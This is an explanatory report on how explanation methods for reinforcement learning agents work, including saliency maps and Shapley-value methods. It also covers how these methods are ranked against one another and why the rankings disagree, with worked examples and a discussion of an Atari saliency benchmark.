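# Comparing explanation methods for sequential decision-making agents, and why their rankings disagree

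## Agents, explanations and rankings

Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of why a trained agent acts as it does. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to pick actions that lead to a high total reward. Such agents play video games, control robots and run communication networks. Most now choose their actions with a neural network, and people cannot work out from the numbers inside the network why an agent turned left, for example. Researchers have published well over two hundred papers on methods for explaining agents' choices but far fewer on which methods are better, and the existing comparisons rank the methods differently.

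### An agent at a fork

In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork in a path. A coin worth 1 point is one step to the left, and a treasure worth 10 is three steps to the right. Picking up either one ends the game, and the agent cannot turn back once it has chosen a direction. The state is what the agent observes at the fork: its own position, the coin and the treasure. The task is the path and its points. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. At the fork, this agent's policy is to go right 80% of the time and left 20%.

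Rewards count for less the later they come, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, here 0.9. Going left gives 1 point immediately. Going right gives nothing on the first two steps and 10 points on the third, which are discounted to 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. An action's Q-value in a given state is the total discounted reward expected from taking that action and then following the policy, so the Q-values here are 1 for left and 8.1 for right. A real agent has to estimate its Q-values from experience, and the estimates can be wrong.

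The state-value is what the fork is worth before the agent has chosen. It averages the Q-values, weighting each by how often the policy picks that action. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus that average. In the notation of Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

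A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

So the fork has a state-value of 0.8 × 8.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.68. Going right has an advantage of 1.42 and going left has one of −5.68. Many game-playing agents leave out the randomness. A deep Q-network, for example, outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest Q-value. Such an agent would always go right, so its state-value at the fork would be 8.1, and the advantages would be 0 for right and −7.1 for left.

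### What an explanation can look like

Suppose the agent goes right and someone asks why. The methods that researchers compare give very different kinds of answer.

| Kind of explanation | What it outputs | What it might output at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A score for each input feature; for an image, a heat map called a saliency map | A high score for the treasure, a low one for the coin |
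| Decisive moments | The time steps that mattered most to the result | The fork itself, since no later step offers a choice |
| Readable copy of the policy | A decision tree, program or set of rules that imitates the agent | "If the treasure is within five steps, go right" |
| Reward forecast | The rewards that the agent's network predicts, step by step or source by source | 0, then 0, then 10 |
| Example video | A clip of the agent acting in this state or a similar one | A recorded walk to the treasure |

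The types of explanation overlap a little. HIGHLIGHTS, which Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) list among the main types in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, picks out important moments and shows them as short video clips. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a readable copy of an agent can perform well and match the agent closely, yet still explain the copy rather than the agent. For example, the rule about five steps may reproduce every move of an agent whose network computes something else.

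The kinds of explanation also answer different questions. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish "why did the agent take this action?" from "what is the agent working to achieve?". An agent may take thousands of actions on the way to a goal, so even a perfect explanation of one action may not reveal the goal. A saliency map addresses a single action by showing which pixels mattered. A forecast of the next 40 steps of reward, one of the explanations that Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, doesn't show this, but it gives much more information about where the agent is heading.

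Research covers these questions unevenly. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counted 176 works with methods for explaining a whole policy, 90 for a single action, and only 13 for a particular sequence of actions, even though acting in sequence sets these agents apart. He suspects the field inherited its habits from work on classifiers, which explains either a single decision or the whole system.

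### Why agents are harder to explain than classifiers

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into breeds of dog. It learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. The agent at the fork has no such label, because its designers specified the points for the coin and the treasure but didn't specify that turning right was the correct move. Towers and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of evaluation to this difference. Researchers have mostly worked around it by asking people to predict the agent's next action, since those predictions can at least be checked. But the agent was trained to maximize the sum of rewards over a whole episode, so the next action matters only for its effect on that sum.

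Those rewards also arrive late. Bekkemoen (2023) notes in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* that a learning agent does not necessarily get feedback on every decision, and that each decision has short- and long-term consequences. In the forked path, the step to the right earns nothing when the agent takes it, but the cause of the choice is visible. In a longer game it may not be. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) warn in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that a delayed reward can influence a decision without being discernible in the current state. A heat map cannot show such a reward, because it only colours what is on the screen.

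The third difficulty arises only for agents that output Q-values, and it matters a great deal for rankings. Suppose a lamp hangs over the fork, and whenever it is lit the game adds 50 points to the next step's reward, whatever the agent does. When the lamp is lit, the Q-values rise to 51 for left and 58.1 for right, and the state-value rises to 56.68. The advantages stay at −5.68 and 1.42 because the lamp raises the value of both actions by the same amount.

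The correct saliency map depends on the question being asked. The map should highlight the lamp if the question is why the Q-value of "right" is so high, since the lamp contributes 50 of the 58.1 points, but not if the question is why the agent went right rather than left. A single Q-value combines the worth of the state with the worth of the action, and Huber and colleagues observe that people who draw saliency maps for such agents often ignore this. Q-values can vary widely between states in practice, and those of their own Pac-Man agent were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others.

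*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced a network with separate streams for the state-value and the advantages, which a final layer combines into Q-values. The saliency maps of the two streams differ. In the driving game Enduro, according to *Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain* (2021), the value stream tracks the road, while the advantage stream produces high numbers when a crash is imminent. On an empty road, the steering direction hardly matters, so no action has much advantage over another.

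### Two kinds of disagreement

Two attribution methods can attribute the same decision to different things. If an agent moves right, for example, one heat map might highlight the treasure and another the coin. This explanation disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to know why the agent moved right.

This report is about a different problem, ranking disagreement, in which one evaluation finds method A the best and D the worst, while another evaluation of the same methods finds D the best. This is a problem for anyone choosing a method or reading a paper's claim that one method "outperforms" the rest.

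Neither kind of disagreement implies the other. Methods can produce very different heat maps that every evaluation ranks the same way, and rankings can change even when the heat maps stay the same. In the game with the lamp, if one method's maps always highlight the lamp and another's always highlight the treasure, the lamp method ranks higher when the maps are scored on how well they account for the Q-value. The treasure method ranks higher when the same maps are scored on how well they account for the advantage.

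### Fidelity, and why one idea yields many scores

Most evaluations without human subjects try to measure fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what drives the agent's decision. Researchers can't observe this directly. According to Cheng and colleagues, they usually remove the features or moments that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. They can also remove what the explanation marks as unimportant, which should barely affect performance. For an insertion metric, they start with a fully obscured screen, restore pixels in order of claimed importance, and measure how quickly the agent's output recovers.

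Anyone running one of these tests has to choose a fill and an output to measure. The fill is what replaces the hidden treasure, such as black, a blur or random noise. Huber and colleagues used two fills and two outputs, the Q-value and the advantage, so each heat map received four fidelity scores. A path with a black square where the treasure was may also look like nothing the agent saw in training, so a change in its behaviour could reflect the unfamiliar image as much as the loss of the treasure.

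The other broad approach is to ask people, and advocates of each approach have a fair complaint about the other. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that computes fidelity and stability scores, rests partly on the argument that human judges reward persuasive explanations, since people favour simple ones. Huber and colleagues likewise warn that user studies alone might measure only how convincing a saliency map looks. Gyevnar and Towers reply, in effect, that explanations exist for people. They find that researchers overwhelmingly prefer to measure fidelity and performance, and that those who recruit participants commonly ask for opinions about an explanation instead of testing what the participants can do with it. Both complaints can be right. An explanation may be faithful but unreadable, or clear but false, so fidelity scores and user studies measure different things, and a method can lead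 on one and trail on the other without contradiction.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Two rankings can differ by anything from a swap of two neighbours to a reversal of the whole list. Two statistics measure how much they differ.

Spearman's rho compares a pair of rankings. For each method, take the difference d between its places in the two rankings, square it, and add up the squares. With n methods and no ties:

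ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 when the orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Values near 0 mean that you can infer little about one order from the other.

Kendall's W handles several rankings at once. Add up each method's places across all m rankings to get its rank sum R, and let R̄ be the average of those sums. Then:

W = 12 Σ (R − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

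If all the rankings agree, the rank sums spread as far apart as they can and W is 1. If the rankings cancel out, every method ends up with the same sum and W is 0. There are no negative values, because three or more rankings cannot all be the reverse of one another. (Kendall's tau, which also turns up in this literature, is another statistic for pairs, like rho.)

Take four invented methods and three invented evaluations:

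| Method | Fidelity, black fill | Fidelity, noise fill | Accuracy of users | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The two fidelity rankings differ only in the order of A and B, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The user ranking is the reverse of the black-fill ranking, so the squared differences add up to 20 and rho is −1. Between the noise-fill and user rankings, the squared differences add up to 18 and rho is −0.8. Across all three rankings, the average rank sum is 7.5, the squared deviations from it add up to 5, and W is 60/540, or about 0.11.

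In the table, two evaluations nearly agree and the third contradicts both, which gives a W of 0.11. W could be just as low if all three disagreed with one another, so it is worth comparing the evaluations in pairs as well.

High values of rho also need careful interpretation. Four methods have only 24 possible orders, and 4 of those have a rho of 0.8 or more with any given ranking, so a random order would reach 0.8 one time in six. Rho also gives no special weight to first place. The two fidelity tests above agree at 0.8 but rank different methods first, which matters to a reader who wants only the best one. Finally, ranks don't show how far apart the methods scored. If A and B are practically tied, their swap may be just noise, and only the underlying scores can show that.

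### How few comparisons exist

All this is harder to sort out because few comparisons exist. In their 2022 survey, Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 12 of 49 papers and called for benchmarks with standard tasks and metrics. The later journal version of the survey covered 74 papers, and Towers and colleagues report that 16 of them included user studies. Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers, in a sample running to 2024. The three samples overlap and their selection rules differ, so they are poor evidence of a trend over time, but the share of papers with user studies is between a fifth and a quarter in each.

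A user study may test a new method only against no explanation at all. Saulières also counted the papers that compare their approach with other explanation methods for such agents, and again found 55 of the 238. A team introducing a method has an interest in how that comparison turns out, and it usually picks the tasks and the metric too. Studies that set out to compare existing methods are rarer. When Huber and colleagues compared saliency maps for Atari agents in 2021, they knew of no earlier work that had computed and compared the fidelity of different saliency methods for agents of this kind.

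Researchers don't yet know whether a single ranking of explanation methods exists. Rachum and colleagues propose to test this by giving an AI coding agent one explanation method at a time, along with a deliberately broken game-playing or control agent to repair, and scoring how well the repaired agent performs. Their first hypothesis is that different methods will help with different faults, in which case no single scale can order them. They say it would count against this hypothesis if the methods were all about equally useless, or if they differed only in overall strength, so that the same order held for every fault. In their August 2026 paper, they describe the design and leave the pilot run for later.

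## How the compared attribution methods score an input

Nine attribution methods recur in the studies that rank explanations of agents. Each scores the input features by comparing the network's output on the real input with its output on altered inputs, but the methods differ greatly in how they alter the input and compare the outputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method of this kind requires assumptions, because someone has to decide what the absence of a feature means or which reference input to use.

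For example, an agent's network might output (2, 1, 0), one number for each of three actions, so the agent takes the first action. Hiding feature A changes the outputs to (0, −1, −2), and hiding feature B changes them to (1, 1, 0). Feature A therefore raises all three outputs equally, while feature B raises only the first, which is why the agent prefers the first action to the second.

### Hiding one region at a time

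Occlusion Sensitivity is the simplest of the nine. A square patch of one colour, usually black, slides across the screen, and the network processes each altered screen x′. The pixels under the patch get the score

S = Q(x, a\*) − Q(x′, a\*)

where a\* is the action the agent chose on the intact screen x. Huber and colleagues compute 1 − Q(x′, a\*) instead, which gives the same map after normalization because the two formulas differ by the same constant at every pixel. In the example, A scores 2 − 0 = 2 and B scores 2 − 1 = 1.

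Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that a solid patch adds edges and colours of its own. A grey square, for instance, might make a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. Their method, Noise Sensitivity, blurs a small round area instead. (*XRL-Bench* calls it Perturbation Saliency.) Blurring the ball in Pong smears its pixels, which makes its position less certain without painting anything new on the screen. They repeat this at every fifth pixel and enlarge the result to full size. The score adds up the changes in all the outputs:

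S = ½ Σₐ (z(x, a) − z(x′, a))²

Here z(x, a) is the network's output for action a. Feature A scores ½(4 + 4 + 4) = 6 and feature B scores ½(1 + 0 + 0) = 0.5. Squaring removes the sign, so a feature that supports the chosen action can score the same as one that counts against it.

This formula means something different on a deep Q-network than it did on the agents Greydanus and colleagues studied. Those agents had separate outputs for the policy and the state-value, and each got its own saliency map. The policy outputs were logits, the raw numbers that a softmax function converts into probabilities:

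P(x, a) = exp(z(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(z(x, b))

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged. So if (2, 1, 0) are logits, hiding feature A doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but A still scores 6. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper saliency maps. Using probabilities instead would give A a score of 0 and B a score of about 0.05. If (2, 1, 0) are Q-values, the 6 reflects a fall in expected reward, but the agent still chooses the same action.

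The agents also had a memory of earlier frames, and the blur affects only the newest one. A map can therefore understate the importance of an object that was clearly visible in a recent frame.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to keep features like A out of the map. They give a chess position in which the program traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop move. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but taking it off the board lowers the value of every move, so the older formulas mark it as important. SARFA applies the softmax to the Q-values and measures how much of its share the chosen action loses:

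Δp = P(x, a\*) − P(x′, a\*)

A further term, K, concerns the other actions. It compares how they divide up their part of the softmax before and after the change, leaving a\* out. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures the gap between those two distributions and is 0 when they are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

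S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Hiding feature A leaves the chosen action's share at 0.665, so Δp is 0 and A's SARFA score is 0. Hiding feature B cuts the share to 0.422, so Δp is 0.243. The other two actions keep their outputs of 1 and 0, so D is 0, K is 1 and B's SARFA score is 0.39. SARFA therefore ranks B first, while Occlusion Sensitivity and Noise Sensitivity rank A first.

The appendix to Huber and colleagues' paper defines K differently, as the divergence D itself. Feature B would then score 0 instead of 0.39, and A's score would be 0 divided by 0. Features would also score higher for disturbing the other actions, which is the opposite of what Puri and colleagues intended. This definition may only be a misprint, and it affects the comparison's results only if the code uses it too.

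Even as originally defined, K can have little effect. Puri and colleagues wanted it to suppress features such as a black pawn whose removal makes some other move more attractive. Suppose that hiding a feature C changes the outputs to (2, 2, 0), which raises the second action's output and leaves the chosen action's unchanged. SARFA gives C a score of 0.325, compared with 0.329 if K were fixed at 1. Occlusion Sensitivity gives C a score of 0. The softmax also makes SARFA depend on the scale of the rewards. If every output in the example were ten times larger, B's score would rise from 0.39 to 0.67. Since Q-values can differ widely between states, SARFA scores from different states are hard to compare.

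### Hiding many regions at once

Hiding one region at a time fails when two regions give the agent the same information. If a game shows the treasure both on the path and on a small map in the corner, hiding either one may not change the agent's output, so both score 0. RISE and LIME avoid this by hiding random combinations of regions.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed their method for image classifiers. It draws a coarse grid and keeps each cell with probability p. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the screen, shifts it by a random amount, and multiplies the screen by it, so that the hidden areas fade to black. The network's output f for the chosen action is recorded for each of N such masks, and pixel λ gets the score

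S(λ) = (1 / (p·N)) Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where Mᵢ(λ) is the value of mask i at that pixel and ⊙ multiplies the screen and the mask pixel by pixel. The grid is coarse because masking single pixels independently can make the output jump erratically, and because it would take many more samples.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing, the formula reduces to the average output over the masks that keep the pixel. Suppose that hiding both A and B gives (−1, −1, −2), and that p is ½. The masks that keep A produce outputs of 2 and 1 for the chosen action, so A scores 1.5. Those that keep B produce 2 and 0, so B scores 1. A pixel with no influence scores 0.5, the average over all masks, so a positive RISE score does not by itself mean that a pixel supported the action.

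LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. A segmentation algorithm first divides the screen into superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels. LIME hides random sets of them, records the network's output f(z) for each altered screen z, and looks for the weights w that minimize

Σ exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²) · (f(z) − w·z′)²

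In this formula, z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which superpixels are visible, d is the distance between the altered screen and the original, and σ sets how quickly a sample's influence falls as d increases. A superpixel's score is its weight, and all but a chosen number of superpixels get a weight of zero. If the model includes a constant term, A gets a weight of 2 and B gets a weight of 1.

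Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. If the network is far from linear even close to the input, no set of weights will describe it well. And some properties, such as a sepia tint over the whole picture, do not correspond to the presence or absence of any patch. Segmentation is also a limit in games because every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score. If a Pac-Man ghost shares a superpixel with a piece of wall, the map doesn't distinguish between them.

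### Adding up small changes

The methods described so far need only the network's inputs and outputs. Integrated gradients also needs the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a feature changes slightly. A gradient at a single point can misrepresent a feature's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the feature is at 2, the gradient is 0, although the feature accounts for the whole increase.

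Their solution is to start from a baseline input x′, such as a black screen, and add up the gradients along the straight line to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The feature in the example now gets a score of 1. The feature scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, approximating the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

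Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a feature that equals its baseline value always scores 0. In Cart Pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, an upright pole has an angle of 0. With a baseline of all zeros, the angle scores 0 when the pole is upright, even if the agent's next push depends heavily on the angle.

### Shapley values and the shortcuts to them

The three methods with SHAP in their names approximate Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) illustrate these values in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* with a parliament of 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can pass one alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third despite their different sizes.

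For an agent, the players are the n input features. Let v(C) be the output when only the features in the set C are known. Feature i then gets the score

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C))

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. This amounts to revealing the features one at a time in a random order, noting how much the output changes when i appears, and averaging over all the orders. LIME is a close relative, since a linear fit like LIME's produces exact Shapley values if the samples get one particular set of weights.

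Shapley values and integrated gradients both divide up the whole change in output, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function min(x₁, x₂). Suppose an agent's value for an action in a game equals the number of chests it can open, which is the smaller of its key and chest counts. The agent has one key and three chests, and the baseline is zero of each. Integrated gradients gives the key a score of 1 and the chests 0, because chests outnumber keys all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so only another key would help. Shapley values give each of them ½. Occlusion Sensitivity gives each of them 1, since removing either lowers the value from 1 to 0, and the scores add up to twice the value being explained. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their own method's answer to the Shapley one is somewhat subjective.

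The exact formula needs the output for every possible set of features. A game screen of 84 × 84 pixels has 7,056 features and 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ sets, so all three SHAP methods in the comparisons approximate the result.

GradientSHAP combines Shapley values with integrated gradients. It draws a baseline x′ at random from a collection of background states, picks a random point on the line from there to the real input, and averages over many draws:

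φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ], with α uniform between 0 and 1

DeepSHAP adapts an earlier method called DeepLIFT, and it also averages over background states:

φᵢ = E[mᵢ(x, x′) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)]

The multiplier mᵢ takes the place of the gradient. At each unit of the network, DeepSHAP divides the change in the unit's output between x′ and x by the change in its input, then multiplies these ratios together from the last layer back to the first. This is fast because it takes one backward pass per background state. Sundararajan and colleagues show that such ratios, unlike true gradients, do not combine correctly across layers. Two networks that give the same output for every input can therefore get different DeepLIFT scores, which is a problem when the goal is to explain an agent's behavior rather than the structure of its network.

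TabularSHAP, the method that *XRL-Bench* introduced, explains the agent's network indirectly, through a model that predicts the agent's actions. It records many states and the agent's action in each, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the action from the state, and uses TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models, to calculate the Shapley values of the trees' prediction. The score is φᵢ as above, with the tree model supplying v. TabularSHAP only works for agents whose input is a table of meaningful numbers, such as a player's position.

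The trees learn from the agent's actions, not its Q-values, so they cannot detect a feature like A, because the agent takes the same action with or without it. The trees also only imitate the agent, so if two features always change together, the trees may rely on one while the agent's network relies on the other.

### What decides the order of A and B

The table applies several of these formulas to the three-action agent, again supposing that hiding both features gives (−1, −1, −2).

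| Method | Change to the input | Output in the formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise Sensitivity | One region blurred | Raw outputs of all actions | 6 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity | One patch blacked out | Raw output of the chosen action | 2 | 1 |
| RISE | Random regions blacked out | Raw output of the chosen action | 1.5 | 1 |
| LIME | Random superpixels hidden | Raw output of the chosen action | 2 | 1 |
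| Shapley values | Every set of features | Raw output of the chosen action | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley values | Every set of features | Softmax share of the chosen action | 0 | 0.24 |
| SARFA | One region blurred or removed | Softmax shares | 0 | 0.39 |

Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP also give 2 and 1 if the hidden state is their only baseline and the network is linear between the hidden and the visible state.

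A ranks first wherever the formula uses raw outputs, and B ranks first wherever it uses shares of the softmax. In the Shapley rows, the same rule gives both orders, so the family of method does not explain the difference. SARFA's output could be used just as easily in Occlusion Sensitivity's procedure. So when a study finds that one of these methods beats the other, the result may reflect the choice of output more than the merits of either technique.

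The example doesn't show the other differences between the methods, because it specifies what happens when a feature disappears. On a real screen, a blur, a black patch and a tiny change along a gradient can affect the same object differently. For instance, blurring an evenly coloured area leaves it unchanged, while blacking it out might greatly change the agent's output.

### The case for Shapley values in reinforcement learning

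Beechey and colleagues argue that much of the earlier work applying Shapley values to agents left it unclear what the scores explained. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), distinguishes three targets and defines v(C) separately for each:

- **Behaviour:** the probability that the agent takes action a, averaged over the states it visits that match the known features, or E[π(a|S) | S_C = s_C].
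- **Prediction:** an estimate of future reward, averaged over the same states, or E[v̂(S) | S_C = s_C].
- **Outcome:** the reward the agent would actually collect if it acted on the known features alone whenever it was in this state, and normally everywhere else.

A game of noughts and crosses shows why prediction and outcome need separate scores. The agent must block a perfect opponent who is about to complete a line. Since the agent also plays perfectly, every game ends in a draw, so the estimate of future reward is 0 in every state and all the prediction scores are 0. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose. None of the nine methods in the comparisons measures this effect on the outcome. They all use the immediate outputs of the network or a copy of it, and never play the game on to see how the missing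 information would change the result.

The main argument for Shapley values here is that only they satisfy four conditions. The scores add up to the difference between knowing every feature and knowing none. Features that contribute equally get equal scores, and a feature that never changes anything gets 0. The scores for a mixture of two policies are the same mixture of their separate scores. The occlusion scores for the key and the chests fail the first condition. The framework also exposes a mistake in some earlier studies, which applied SHAP to the number of the chosen action, so hiding a feature could produce an average such as action 1.5, which does not exist.

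The four conditions specify how to divide v but don't define it. Beechey and colleagues show how much the definition matters with a self-driving car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car uses only the arrow. It turns right in half the states it visits, so the difference to explain at the first sign is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. SVERL gives 0.25 each to the arrow and the distance, because on this route either one is enough to predict the car's turn.

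The distance therefore gets half the credit, even though the car ignores it. An alternative definition of v fills in the hidden features at random, without regard to the known ones, and gives the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0. But it requires knowing what the car would do at a sign that points right and says 2 miles, and no such sign exists. Beechey and colleagues prefer their own definition because they consider a policy's response to an impossible state uninterpretable, and because trained networks rarely ignore an input altogether. Their defence is reasonable if the aim is to find out which information reveals the agent's action, but weak if the aim is fidelity, since anyone who concluded from the 0.25 that the car reads distances would be wrong.

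Beechey and colleagues warn that the scores reveal neither causal mechanisms nor the agent's internal reasoning. They also report that they misread an example in their earlier paper, after accidentally swapping two terms and looking at only some of the feature combinations. The scores also can't simply be averaged to summarise the whole policy, because each feature's behaviour scores measure departures from the agent's average behaviour and so average exactly 0 over the states it visits.

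The computation needed to calculate Shapley values exactly doubles with each added feature. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) reduce it by training one network to estimate v(C) and another to output the Shapley values directly. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, they could calculate the exact values, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, which is too large for exact calculation. Beechey and Şimşek caution that convergence on the larger version shows only that the second network has learned to explain the first network's estimates, which may themselves be wrong. They have not yet tested whether the explanations help people understand an agent.

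## Five saliency methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues compared five of these nine methods (Occlusion Sensitivity, Noise Sensitivity, SARFA, RISE and LIME) on agents that play Atari games. Their benchmark appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. No method did well on every version of their fidelity score, and changing only the fill sometimes nearly reversed the ranking.

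### Comparing maps by eye

A year earlier, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, had compared six gradient-based methods by looking at the maps they produced for agents playing Breakout and the submarine game Seaquest. One method, guided backpropagation, traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way. Another, Grad-CAM, highlights the areas that activate the most influential features in one layer of the network.

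They judged guided backpropagation the best and most stable method overall. But on Breakout it barely marked the agent's paddle, which Grad-CAM and a new variant of it showed clearly. The new variant showed nothing for a well-trained Seaquest agent, yet gave the most readable maps for the same agent early in its training. So the ranking of the methods already seemed to depend on the game and the amount of training, although nobody had measured this.

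Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that guided backpropagation on image classifiers, like an edge detector, produces much the same map after the network's weights are randomised. Rosynski and colleagues argued that this doesn't hold for agents, because the maps had helped them find programming errors, including two in a network that was still scoring over 3,000 points. Finding those errors is evidence that the maps depend on the network, but Rosynski and colleagues did not repeat the randomisation test.

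Measurement remained rare afterwards. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for agents as mainly an exploratory tool.

### The agents and the settings

Huber and colleagues trained one deep Q-network each for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. The network receives the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels. This type of agent plays Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. The team wanted both competent agents and agents prone to errors, as Huber (2024) explains in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. But with only one agent per game, a difference in results between two games could come from the games or from the agents' skill.

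Every method has settings, such as the size of the patch that hides pixels. Researchers often adjust these by hand until the maps look reasonable, which can produce maps that are convincing but wrong. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings and scored each with their fidelity test. They ran LIME with three segmentation algorithms (SLIC, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb), so the five methods became seven variants.

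Testing every combination on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so they used ten. To choose the ten, they ranked 28 versions of Occlusion Sensitivity on 1,000 Pac-Man states and looked for a small set that gave nearly the same order. The best of the 22 sets they tried reached a rho of 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the Q-value. Tuning on so few states of one game is a weakness, because the best settings for Pac-Man may not suit Breakout.

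They also rejected any setting that needed more than three seconds per map, which lowered some methods' scores more than others. Occlusion Sensitivity scored 6.76 in tuning with single-pixel patches, which took 11 seconds, but only 2.33 with the 2 × 2 patches that met the limit. SARFA fell from 7.03 to 1.46 for the same reason, while LIME with SLIC fell only from 3.99 to 3.86.

### The sanity check

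The first of the two tests is Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. The tester draws a saliency map of the trained agent, replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then draws a new map and compares it with the original. The tester then randomises the next layer back as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the agent learned.

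Huber and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 states per game and measured the similarity between maps by Spearman's rho between the pixel scores, by local structure, and by edges. They checked that pairs of random maps scored close to 0 on all three measures. Because a new map might be the original with its sign flipped, they also compared the original with the negative of each new map and kept the higher similarity.

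Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps kept very similar edges, but this is probably weak evidence about the agent, because LIME divides a given screen into the same superpixels, with the same borders, whatever the weights are.

A more serious problem was that Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer produces the network's Q-values. Huber and colleagues tried replacing the method's blur with black circles, which made almost no difference. They also tried replacing its formula with the one from Occlusion Sensitivity, which uses only the chosen action's output, and this made the maps depend strongly on the output layer.

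The original formula adds up the squared changes in all the outputs, so it measures how much the blur disturbs the network overall. Suppose blurring a ghost greatly changes the activity just before the output layer. If the output weights are random, the Q-values will be meaningless, but they will still change a lot, so the ghost will stay bright on the map. The change in a single output depends much more on that output's weights.

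Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a map to be faithful. The fidelity results list only one version of Noise Sensitivity, so they don't show whether the repaired formula would have improved its rank.

### The insertion metric in four versions

The second test, an insertion metric, measures fidelity by restoring a hidden screen, starting with the pixels that the saliency map ranks as most important. Huber and colleagues restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, and recorded the network's output after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these outputs, so it is higher if the output rises early.

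One of their two fills was black, which resembles the background of most Atari games and so roughly deletes objects. The other gave each pixel a random brightness. They left out the opposite test, which deletes the important pixels first, because it seemed too similar to how the saliency maps are made.

The two outputs were the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage. The advantage was calculated by subtracting the plain average of all the Q-values from the chosen action's Q-value. Subtracting the state-value instead would always give 0, because these agents always take the action with the largest Q-value. At the fork in the path, where the Q-values are 1 and 8.1, the plain average is 4.55, so the advantage of going right is 3.55.

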